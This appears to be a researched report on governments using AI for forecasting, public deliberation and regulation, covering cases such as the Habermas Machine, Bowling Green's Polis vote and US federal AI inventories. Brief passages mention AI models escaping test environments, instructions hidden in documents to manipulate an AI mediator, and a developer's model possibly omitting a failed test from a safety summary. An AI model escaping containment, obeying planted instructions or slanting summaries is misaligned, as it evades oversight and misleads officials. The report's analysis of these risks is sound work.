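Collective forecasts by people have a similar weakness. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

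Policy questions are also often conditional. Officials want to know what will happen if they adopt a rule, compared with what will happen if they don't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best people.

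Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead readers about a policy's effect. Congress may be most likely to require location checks on chips when smuggling is surging. In that case, the correct answer to "If Congress requires checks, will smuggling be high next year?" could be yes, even though the checks reduce smuggling. To study whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute uses *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ, which they cannot do with real legislation.

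AI policy most needs forecasts of AI progress, which both people and machines have repeatedly underestimated. In mid-2026 leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, before the year ended, and AI did solve one. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, and some experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is a special problem. But the errors have mostly been in the same direction. In February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' own benchmark by 2028, but several systems had matched it by July. Metaculus's prompt advises favouring the status quo, which works for most questions but may be exactly wrong for questions about AI progress.

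### Forecasts that change the outcome

When a government prevents an event because of a forecaster's warning, the forecaster looks wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, and the health ministry responds by fixing the hospitals' software. The attack may then not happen. If it doesn't, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better, while a complacent rival who said 3% gets 0.0009. Asking for the probability of an attack if the ministry does nothing would be fairer, but nobody could score that forecast once the ministry had acted.

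Publishing a forecast can also cause the event it predicts. If two states have agreed to limit AI training and a respected system puts the chance that one will cheat at 70%, the other has a reason to cheat first. Keeping the forecast secret avoids this but also prevents it from creating shared expectations. Consequence invariance, the training rule for Bengio's Scientist AI, removes the system's incentive to cause the event, but the forecast can still change what its readers do.

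Once officials act on forecasts, other people gain a reason to influence those forecasts. A company that wants to avoid a rule could publish reassuring articles for the forecaster's search step to find, and officials could not detect the deception from the Brier score until after the decision.

### American intelligence agencies

The Pentagon closed an early project, the Policy Analysis Market, in 2003 after members of Congress attacked it (Atlas Institute, 2026). In 2010 the intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded options that paid one point if an event happened, so a price of 0.60 implied a 60% chance. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

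One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market 10 to 20 times in total, or once for every 10,000 to 19,000 forecasts. IARPA, the agencies' research arm, also funded a competition between teams of forecasters from 2010 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, forecast more accurately than the market. None of the interviewees knew of an attempt to use such forecasts in a finished report.

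Supporters overstate the evidence that the market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Reports rarely state probabilities, so for the comparison, researchers had five analysts read the reports and supply numbers. These analysts had already made their own forecasts on the same questions. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) urges caution about the result.

The market closed because no agency wanted to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their research remit, and the funding expired in 2020.

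Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals what had kept forecasts out of intelligence reports. Most already had some connection to forecasting projects, so they probably viewed forecasting more favourably than their peers did.

| Obstacle | Share who cited it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
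| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Forecasts whose reasoning nobody could follow | 8% |

"Bureaucratic politics" includes the fears of analysts who had built their careers on expertise. They did not want a crowd to outrank them or a score to count against them at their next review.

The main advantages of AI forecasters over a crowd of people are that they are faster, cheaper and easier to question, and that they write out their reasons. These address the two obstacles that hardly anyone mentioned. New accuracy results might persuade some of the doubters. An analyst can also consult an AI forecaster without an agency adopting a programme, which removes the handover problem that ended the market. But a minister who has no use for a probability such as 63% will not find it more useful because an AI produced it in ten minutes.

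### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform, in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. Users bet on questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that 1,300 people in 41 departments made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year, about eight each. By February 2023 the platform had about 2,000 forecasters. Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, called it a success and cited it as a model when the National Intelligence Council announced another American pilot.

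That success was in getting people to take part. No public account links a particular decision to a Cosmic Bazaar forecast, and there has been little public news of the platform since 2023. Its effect may have been on the officials who used it, who had to state their beliefs as numbers and then find out whether they were right. INFER continues as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and ForecastBench was still taking questions from it in July 2026. There is no public evidence that any decision depended on INFER either.

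### AI forecasts in government offices

There is also no public evidence that any government routinely relies on an AI forecaster, though intelligence agencies might not disclose one. Among civil servants, the idea is still a future scenario. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the leader of a foresight team in Britain's Cabinet Office describes three possible futures for government analysts over the next five years, and analysts concentrate on forecasting in only one, "Prediction Engines". Neither cost nor technology is keeping ministries from trying an AI forecaster, since hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring tournament, which had a prize fund of $50,000.

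A ministry could run its own trial. Officials would write questions they face in their work, as Good Judgment recommends, and the ministry's analysts and an AI system would answer them separately. In Metaculus's spring results, the margin of error on 99 shared questions was about 3.6 points either way, which is small enough to detect a gap like the one in 2025 but too large to rank two nearly equal forecasters. A ministry could collect that many outcomes within months on bills, court cases and chip exports, but it could not score a forecast made today about AI's abilities in five years until late 2031.

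## AI-assisted public deliberation

Forecasts help officials judge what is likely to happen, but officials also need to know which responses the public would accept. Consultations such as those sorted by Consult collect people's answers separately. In public deliberation, participants also weigh one another's reasons and may change their minds.

Public deliberation is usually slow and involves few people. A typical citizens' assembly, a group of residents who study and debate a question, has 50 to 200 members, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026). Town halls are open to everyone but favour people with free time and confidence. The paper also argues that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the process was fair, so good deliberation could help a government carry out decisions as well as make them.

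AI might let many more people take part in public deliberation, because a model can read every contribution and draft a statement that the whole group might support. Researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested such a system, the Habermas Machine. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people will agree if they reason together under ideal conditions.

### How the Habermas Machine works

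The system acts as a mediator that deals with each participant privately. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion, 65 words on average.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
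4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts to show the group.
5. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
6. Each participant writes a criticism of the winner. The system drafts new statements in response, the group ranks them, and everyone chooses between the old winner and the new one.

The voting rule matters because counting first choices can reward divisive statements. For example, statement A might propose lowering the voting age, B might propose trying the lower age in local elections first, and C might propose keeping the age at 18.

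| Participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| One | B | A | C |
| Two | C | B | A |

Statements A and C each get two of the five first-choice votes, and B gets one. But three of the five people prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C. The Schulze method, a ranked-choice rule the system can use, picks the statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one, so B wins. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting their supporters' votes.

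Like Consult, the Habermas Machine follows fixed steps and is therefore non-agentic.

### What the experiments found

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in Science, reports a DeepMind team's experiments with 5,734 British adults. One experiment compared group statements written by an AI with those written by human mediators. The team formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator, who earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters also found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority view.

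The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after criticism. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, although participants still endorsed them more strongly after the team adjusted for length. The result therefore shows that the AI was somewhat better than a motivated amateur. It also took seconds, while people needed several minutes.

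The team measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 80 − 20 = 60 points, and a three-to-two split scores 20. Using the system raised the score by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that ended up unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

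A further 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. Groups converged about as much when a human mediator's statement won as when the AI's did, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, human or AI, draft a shared statement.

To check whether the system ignored minorities, the team also converted each text into numbers and measured how close the group statement was to each side. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those revised after criticism. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

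Finally, the team ran an online assembly of 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. The assembly discussed nine issues over three weekly sessions, and views moved in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not move. The assembly skipped the usual stages in which members hear from experts and check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system would turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement.

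### Distrust and the aim of consensus

The people in these experiments had already agreed to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) studied whether others would. They showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a public discussion, such as summarising contributions, and randomly attributed each task to a person or an AI.

Respondents were less interested in joining a discussion when an AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be of lower quality. Their interest was 0.30 points lower on a scale where answers averaged about 4 and typically varied by 2 points either way. They particularly disliked AI for summarising and organising arguments, which researchers consider it best suited to, but rated it about the same as people for checking facts.

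The drop is modest, but people who saw few benefits and many risks in AI accounted for most of it. If they stay away, an AI-run discussion loses critics of AI, which would be a serious bias when the subject is AI policy. The DeepMind results suggest that trying the system might win some of them over, but people deciding whether to sign up usually haven't tried it.

Other critics object to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Members of the DeepMind team address this in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They use "common ground" to mean things people accept for the sake of the conversation, which can include a statement of exactly where the group disagrees. A minister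 may find such a statement more useful than a vague one that everyone endorses, because it identifies the choice somebody has to make.

The same essay identifies a weakness in the third step of the procedure. Language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. These people's votes would then count equally but be recorded less accurately. Ranking the drafts themselves gives participants some protection, though they can only rank the drafts the system shows them.

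### Bowling Green's million votes

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025 and expects 233,000 by 2050. In February 2025 it asked people what they wanted for the county over the next 25 years. Anyone who lived, worked or spent time there could post ideas and vote on other people's. The voting ran on Polis, open-source software that groups participants by how they vote.

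Government Technology reported that 7,890 people cast more than a million votes in 33 days. About 5% of the county's population took part, a large turnout for a planning exercise. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, told PBS that a town hall on a couple of topics draws 23 people, 20 of whom are unhappy.

After the voting closed, Jigsaw, a Google technology incubator, used Sensemaker, an AI tool that runs on Gemini, to group the ideas by theme and measure agreement on each. The resulting public report had 12 topics and 70 subtopics. In *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, Jigsaw describes getting insights from 3,940 ideas "in minutes rather than months".

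The county took another 13 months to turn those insights into a plan. Eight groups of volunteers, mostly local leaders, reviewed the results alongside their own proposals and wrote recommendations. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), presented to the county's governing body in April, combines the recommendations into nine priorities, including early childhood education, land use and better career training.

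The plan's priorities only partly match the votes. *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which prepares the results for county planners, describes walkability as one of the clearest priorities in the data and reports strong concern about traffic and flooding. The plan's first priority is a shared story and brand for the region, and its short summaries of the nine priorities do not mention sidewalks. Two of the volunteer groups worked on storytelling and tourism, which probably explains the emphasis. The leaders who set up the groups had more influence over the list than the residents who supplied the ideas.

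The votes may have more effect on the county's 2027 comprehensive plan, which will guide zoning and public investment. The analysis sorts the ideas under the plan's existing headings, such as housing and transport. The summary of MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) called government action on the results "the real test". By April 2026 the county had used the results to write plans, but the decisions on zoning and spending were still to come.

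### Engaged California

California's Office of Data and Innovation runs a similar programme called Engaged California. In its first pilot, after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, more than 900 people weighed 19 policy options. An opinion article in the Miami Herald credits their plan with shaping decisions on burying power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. Carnegie Endowment, whose California office helps to develop the programme, also praises it for linking public input to action. A state rebuilding after a wildfire would probably consider all three measures anyway, so the deliberation's effect is hard to judge.

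The second pilot asked state employees how to make government more efficient. All 247,000 had access, according to QOSHE's *Good news* (2026), and 1,469 (about 0.6%) took part. Staff first had a model extract each solution proposed in the 2,477 comments so that they could rank them by popularity, according to the office's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees*. The comments were too long and layered for that, so the office instead sorted them into 10 themes and 65 subthemes.

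Researchers built the list of themes by hand from a random sample, and the model applied it to the rest. The model sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes to a comment it could not classify. Staff found the problem by looking for outliers, rewrote the instructions and labelled the last difficult cases themselves. The office says the ideas have since informed a fellowship programme, a state website on government results and several case studies. These outcomes are modest, and no published figure shows how much more efficient the government became.

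### Californians deliberate about AI

The programme's third topic was AI itself. From 7 May to 2 July 2026, any Californian could answer questions about using AI at work and its effect on jobs, and suggest what the government should do. Engaged California reports 2,706 participants, about one Californian in 14,000. The state then invited some of them to small online discussions. It chose them by lottery from participants who had expressed interest (*California wants to hear from you on AI*).

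The state published the findings on 13 October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes had the strongest support:

- holding AI companies accountable for harm
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources
- setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely

Although the questionnaire was about work, participants evidently wanted to talk about more than jobs. One wanted developers to test models for bias before release, and another wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box".

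Five weeks later the governor's office announced proposals for mandatory safety standards, independent testing, emergency power to shut down dangerous models and limits on AI that designs its own successors. These fit the first and third themes well. But *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a report that a state agency wrote after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and cites recent incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments. The state had strong reasons to propose these rules without the deliberation. Public support may make them easier to pass and defend, which would be a real contribution even if the deliberation did not shape them.

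### Who takes part, and who has to act

Deliberation is meant to strengthen a government's ability to decide, and AI speeds up part of the work. California went from opening its AI questionnaire to publishing a report in about five months. By contrast, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the public consultation process used to rewrite US rules for allocating donated kidneys took 20 years. The new rules were widely praised, so faster deliberation of that quality would be valuable.

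A large turnout does not make participants representative, however. Ideas in Bowling Green received an average of roughly 250 votes each. If the voters had been a random sample, each result would usually be within about six percentage points of the county's real opinion. Because they were volunteers, nobody can calculate such a margin, and more volunteers would not fix that. A lottery among people who signed up, like California's, prevents the most persistent from filling every seat but cannot include anyone who never signed up. We the People, a national project that Bowling Green inspired, recruited about 2,500 randomly chosen Americans, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be goes nationwide*. Random selection gives a better picture of the country, but most people never get a chance to speak.

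Summaries can also hide minority views. Suppose 70% of voters support each of two ideas. Support for the first is about the same in large and small groups of residents, while support for the second is 95% in a group of 700 and 12% in a group of 300. A list ranked by popularity would rank the ideas equally. Bowling Green's planners use a "consensus index" that measures how evenly support is spread across groups of voters, which would mark the second idea as polarising. California let readers browse all its labelled comments, so they could still find an unusual suggestion that few people had made. Both approaches depend on choices by staff, not on the model's skill at summarising.

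The largest gap is between what participants recommend and what governments decide. Neither Warren County nor California promised to adopt what participants wanted, and elected governments have good reasons not to promise that to a few thousand volunteers. They could still publicly answer every recommendation, saying whether they accept it and why. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill AB 2103 would have the office give legislators detailed information each year on every deliberation. Such reports would make it easier to see when an agency had ignored the public, though they would not force it to act.

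### Fast facilitation

AI-run deliberation could become part of ordinary government meetings. Forethought describes a design called fast facilitation, in which an AI privately interviews 3 to 300 people, each at a convenient time. The AI then maps the points of agreement and disagreement, does background research, and works out who is most likely to have information that would change its understanding of the issue. Finally, it proposes a statement or a next step and revises it in response to complaints. Important decisions would go through more rounds than minor ones.

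For example, five ministries that disagree about reporting rules for AI companies might each spend 20 minutes with the system instead of attending several meetings. This might show that four would accept quarterly reports and that the fifth objects only to publishing them. Officials would then only need to discuss whether to publish the reports.

Forethought considers this fairly feasible, since the Habermas Machine did a version of it with much older models. It is less sure that current models can accurately map a discussion that is still changing. It suggests starting with meeting preparation, where the AI lists what needs discussion and people make the decisions.

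Participants might also try to cheat. An official could lie about a ministry's position or hide instructions to the AI in a document. Forethought thinks that keeping contributions open to inspection may be enough to deter cheating, but openness conflicts with private interviews, which encourage people to admit what they would really accept.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because AI mediators save time for organisers but not for participants, who still have to read and write. This would turn a tool into something closer to an agent, and the evidence so far is discouraging. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of models agreed more than real groups of people had. The task was a reasoning problem rather than a political question, but a government that relied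 on AI representatives could easily believe that a dispute was over when it was not.

### The risk of a persuasive mediator

A mediator that helps people change their minds could also steer them toward a view somebody has chosen. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The Habermas Machine was trained to produce statements that a group will endorse, not to win people over to a particular view. But the assembly's opinions still shifted, and the models in the persuasion study are far stronger than the one DeepMind used.

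The DeepMind team tested for steering by checking whether groups moved towards a position when the system's statements leaned that way. They found no significant link, but the estimate was positive and uncertain enough (p = 0.15) that the test could have missed a moderate effect. The test also measured only whether a statement leaned towards agreeing or disagreeing, so it could not detect whether the system left out one side's best argument.

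An operator could steer the Habermas Machine without altering the votes. A government that wanted to keep the voting age at 18 could instruct the drafting model to write only statements that support doing so. Even if the second model predicted everyone's preferences accurately and the voting rule counted them fairly, the group would receive the most acceptable version of the government's policy. Participants could object, but the same drafting model would write the revision.

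Fast facilitation would be harder to police because the AI talks to each person alone. When a human chair asks a slanted question in a meeting, the other members hear it and can protest. If the AI pressed doubters harder than everyone else across 300 private interviews, no participant would know.

Several precautions would help. Participants could write their own statements and enter them in the vote, so that a biased drafting model would not control the options. An independent body could run the same opinions through AI mediators from different developers and compare the statements. Participants could agree to let auditors read the interviews afterwards. California's data office already records every version of its instructions to the model, so it knows which instructions and which model produced a result. Publishing that record before a deliberation starts would let opponents of the government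 look for bias while there is still time to correct it.

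## Whether governments adopt tools as fast as AI changes

The cases so far each cover one tool in one place. The best record for a whole government is the inventory of AI uses that American federal agencies publish every year. The latest, for 2025, lists about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, but only about three in ten seem to be in regular operation.

### What the American inventory counts

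An entry in the federal AI inventory can be a plan, a pilot, a working system or a retired one. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies reported uses for 2025, up from 21 for 2023, and that the total number of uses grew fivefold over those two years. Among entries with a stated stage, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the retired share at about 9%, which leaves roughly 31% in operation.

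Some of the growth comes from a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 because it began to list research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose by about 50%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a rise of 105% for the same 2025 inventory because it starts from a lower count for 2024.

The inventory leaves out the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. Defense officials counted 378 uses in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The inventory also omits AI that agencies used through DOGE, the team behind SweetREX, and gives little information about how much work each tool does. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White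 House budget office (OMB), lets agencies report ordinary commercial products together, so a chatbot with 10,000 users can share an entry with other products while a pilot with five users has its own.

Chatbots have spread fastest. A senior OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini in 2025. But access doesn't always lead to daily use. When Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gave Copilot to more than 7,000 public servants in the first half of 2024, only about a third of those it surveyed used it every day.

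Specialised tools are concentrated in a few agencies. Large agencies reported an average of 211 AI uses each for 2025, while small ones reported five. A small regulator may need fewer tools, but it also has fewer people to choose and test them.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that none of the agencies systematically recorded the lessons, such as which contract terms protected its data. OMB had told agencies to share this knowledge in a common online library, but officials said their own policies did not require them to collect it. All four agencies agreed to change those policies. Officials also told GAO that they had trouble finding AI experts to evaluate companies' bids.

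Safeguards have fallen behind too. Agencies must describe the precautions they take with "high-impact" uses, where AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects. Brookings reports that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information.

### Britain's slipping deadlines

The evidence on Britain comes mostly from Parliament. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, published *Use of AI in Government*. The committee concluded that the government faced an "uphill struggle" to adopt AI across the public sector, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). One reason was that 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated in 2024. Old systems often store records in forms that newer software cannot read, so AI tools cannot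 analyse them.

Even the 28% figure is uncertain. DSIT, the technology department, later told the committee that its 2024 data on outdated systems had gaps and had not been updated (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026).

DSIT accepted most of the committee's advice but missed most of the deadlines. The table combines PublicTechnology's report with Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), which summarises a letter DSIT sent in May.

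| Task | First deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the cost of outdated systems | January 2026 | Moved to autumn 2026 |
| Track the money meant for replacing them | January 2026 | Moved to May, then to autumn 2026 |
| Improve how departments buy AI | January 2026 | Moved to September 2026 |
| Report on closing the skills gap | March 2026 | Sent in May 2026 |
| Strengthen digital leadership in departments | June 2026 | Moved to December 2026 |

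For the first task, the department blamed the time it took to find enough staff and money. The skills report did not resolve the issue either, and the committee wrote again in June. Mian (2026), DSIT's most senior official, replied with a promise of a workforce strategy and conceded that the government did not have "clear AI demand forecasts". The government wants digital, data and cyber specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, up from about 5%. If the civil service stays the same size, the number of specialists must grow by about 19% a year for four years.

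The committee's chair, Clifton-Brown (2026), had already complained that the government's digital roadmap was "short on detail" about how and when it would raise productivity. Global Government Forum reports that DSIT has also paused its strategy on when departments should build technology rather than buy it.

Some of this delay is defensible. DSIT closed tools such as Redbox partly so more people could work on replacing old systems, which it called "our most urgent task". A department that connects its records first may adopt AI later but get more out of it.

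### The offices that oversee AI

Preparing for autonomous agents depends more on the few offices that oversee AI than on ministries in general. Three of the best known are the EU's AI Office, which enforces European rules on general-purpose models; the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models; and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does similar work inside the US Commerce Department.

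The European, British and American government offices for AI are small. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. The British government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the predecessor of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Corporate investment in AI passed $250 billion that year, about 25,000 times the American amount, according to a Stanford estimate cited by GAO. All three offices may have grown since then.

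AI fits most naturally into the testing work of government AI institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote Inspect, free software that runs a model through large sets of tasks and can have a second language model mark the answers. A few engineers can then run tests that would otherwise need many human graders, and people can check a sample of the marks.

It is harder to tell whether such offices use AI to read what companies send them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that leading developers agreed at the White House in August 2026 to a voluntary framework that lets the US government review their most advanced models. The government did not publish the framework, and in September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent the president a coalition letter asking for its release. Without the text, outsiders cannot judge the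 reviews or any tools used in them.

In a better-documented example from health care, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, questionnaires and other inspection data (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*). An inspector can compare the chatbot's summary with the transcript, so this is close to the simpler kind of AI oversight that Forethought recommends. An office that reviews AI developers could work the same way if it received comparable records.

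### Vaintrob's case for adopting sooner

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), published before most of these figures existed, argued that the US government was falling behind private companies in using AI and would probably fall further behind.

The evidence on government adoption at the time was indirect. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies, including most regulators, were further behind than the average suggested.

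Vaintrob gives several reasons to expect the gap to last. Agencies have few technical staff, buy slowly, run old systems and hold sensitive data under inconsistent rules. An official who tries something new risks blame if it fails and gains little if it works. Companies that use AI well earn money and gain experience, which help them use the next system.

Vaintrob sees three dangers if the government adopts AI too slowly. It may fail to understand and respond to threats that AI creates in time. Power may shift to whoever does use AI well, whether a company or one part of the state. The government may also end up adopting AI in a rush. If a foreign government used AI to break into an agency's computers, for example, the White House might order every department to modernise within weeks. Officials would then buy in a hurry, skip testing and hand work to systems more autonomous than the ones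 they had refused earlier. An agency that had started with small, supervised tools would know what to test and whom to ask for help.

Vaintrob supports this last claim with reasoning but no examples, and there is an argument for waiting. If the British government had waited for commercial assistants instead of building Redbox, it would have lost some months of use but saved the cost of building it. Waiting is more dangerous when a tool needs preparation that nobody sells, such as clean records, a tested procedure or staff who can recognise a bad answer.

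The figures since April 2025 support about half of the prediction. Chatbots reached most large agencies quickly, so access has not been the problem. Hiring has gone as Vaintrob feared. Brookings found that just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. AI advertisements reached 318 in 2024, but from the start of 2025 to April 2026 the government posted only 160 for full-time roles. Many of the specialists it hired in 2024 were probably still on probation when the administration cut the workforce, which made them easier to dismiss, though nobody has published how many left.

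Agencies have also rushed without a crisis. In April 2026 they had to make certain high-impact uses of AI meet minimum safeguards or stop using them. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their AI inventories around that time, and that some removed the high-impact label. Vaintrob had warned that agencies drop safeguards they lack the staff to follow, and therefore recommended a few strong ones that are easy to apply.

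### Comparing the speeds

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported up to 27 hours for public models, on newer and harder tasks. If growth was steady, the time horizon doubled about every four months.

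The last column of the table shows how much the time horizon would have grown at that pace while each government process ran.

| Process | From | To | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, from the announcement of its first live trial to its waitlist | May 2025 | July 2026 | 14 | 10-fold |
| US budget for fiscal year 2027, from first planning to first spending | April 2025 | October 2026 | 18 | 19-fold |
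| Measuring the cost of Britain's outdated systems, from recommendation to revised deadline | March 2025 | Autumn 2026 | About 18 | About 19-fold |

The budget row is based on Brookings' observation that agencies begin planning a year and a half before the fiscal year starts. An official who requested money for AI in April 2025 was planning around models that could do an hour's work. By the time the money arrived, models could do more than a day's work. Brookings adds that better systems may make a pilot outdated before it reaches full scale.

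The comparison is rough because METR's two figures come from different sets of tasks, most of them in software, and because a ministry cannot use a tool that fails half the time. A better model would also have done little to speed up Consult's rollout, which was probably held up by a shortage of engineers' time.

The table also compares the world's best models with single offices, though the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues suggested that companies lag behind those models too.

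An agency can get newer models even when purchasing is slow. GAO found that some agencies buy AI as a service, in which the company supplies results continuously and can improve the underlying model without a new purchase. But the agency must test the tool again after each change, as the Department for Transport found with its consultation tool.

Even so, the numbers help to explain Vaintrob's claim that a constant delay becomes a growing gap. If a regulator always uses tools a year behind the best, then at the pace above its tools have about a seventh of the best time horizon. When the best models can do one-hour tasks, the regulator's can do tasks of about eight minutes, a gap of 52 minutes. When the best can do 27-hour tasks, the regulator's can do tasks of nearly four hours, a gap of 23 hours. The ratio is the same, but a company using the best models can now delegate work that takes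 a person several days, while the regulator can delegate half a day's work at most.

### Depending on the companies the government regulates

Governments that close the gap by buying more AI will often be buying it from companies they need to regulate. The government also reviews OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Among the American uses whose entries say who built them, contractors were involved in 72% of those in full operation and about half of those still in development. So agencies may be able to build prototypes alone but need suppliers to run them at scale.

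Dependence on an AI company can weaken regulation without anybody intending it. Suppose a regulator's staff use one company's model for all their correspondence and research, and tests then suggest the model is unsafe. Suspending it would stop the regulator's work, so officials would have a reason to doubt the tests. Vaintrob points to Microsoft as a company that may already have this kind of advantage in Washington, and expects later buyers to have less bargaining power if fewer developers remain.

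The other danger is subversion, where someone shapes a tool to serve their aims instead of the government's. For example, an office might use a developer's model to summarise that developer's safety reports, and one summary might leave out a paragraph about a failed test. The cause could be a mistake, a bias from training or a deliberate instruction, but staff who read only the summaries would not notice the omission.

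The government's own leaders could also shape a tool. One office at the Department of Health and Human Services uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity programmes, a purpose the inventory discloses. An undisclosed instruction in the same tool would affect every file the office holds, more than a biased official could review.

Vaintrob responds that governments should build their own expertise, because officials without it will depend on companies even more. This argument holds for hiring people but less clearly for buying tools. Ten engineers who can test any company's model make a regulator more independent, while 10,000 subscriptions to one model make it more dependent on that model's developer. An office with enough staff could also have two developers' models summarise the same report and investigate the differences, and keep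 a set of invented reports with known faults to test each new version.

Vaintrob also warns that other countries may see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. This concern is strongest for military systems and weak for tools that process reports.

### Competence or willingness

One reader on an online forum objected to Vaintrob's paper, arguing that governments could already regulate AI well enough but did not want to. The reader thought that using more AI would not make governments more willing and might make them less so, because officials who relied on AI would be reluctant to restrict it. Vaintrob concedes in the paper that leaders' judgement, polarisation and selfish choices matter as well as AI adoption. Vaintrob replied to the reader that good policy needs both willingness and competence, and that governments were not on course to have the competence.

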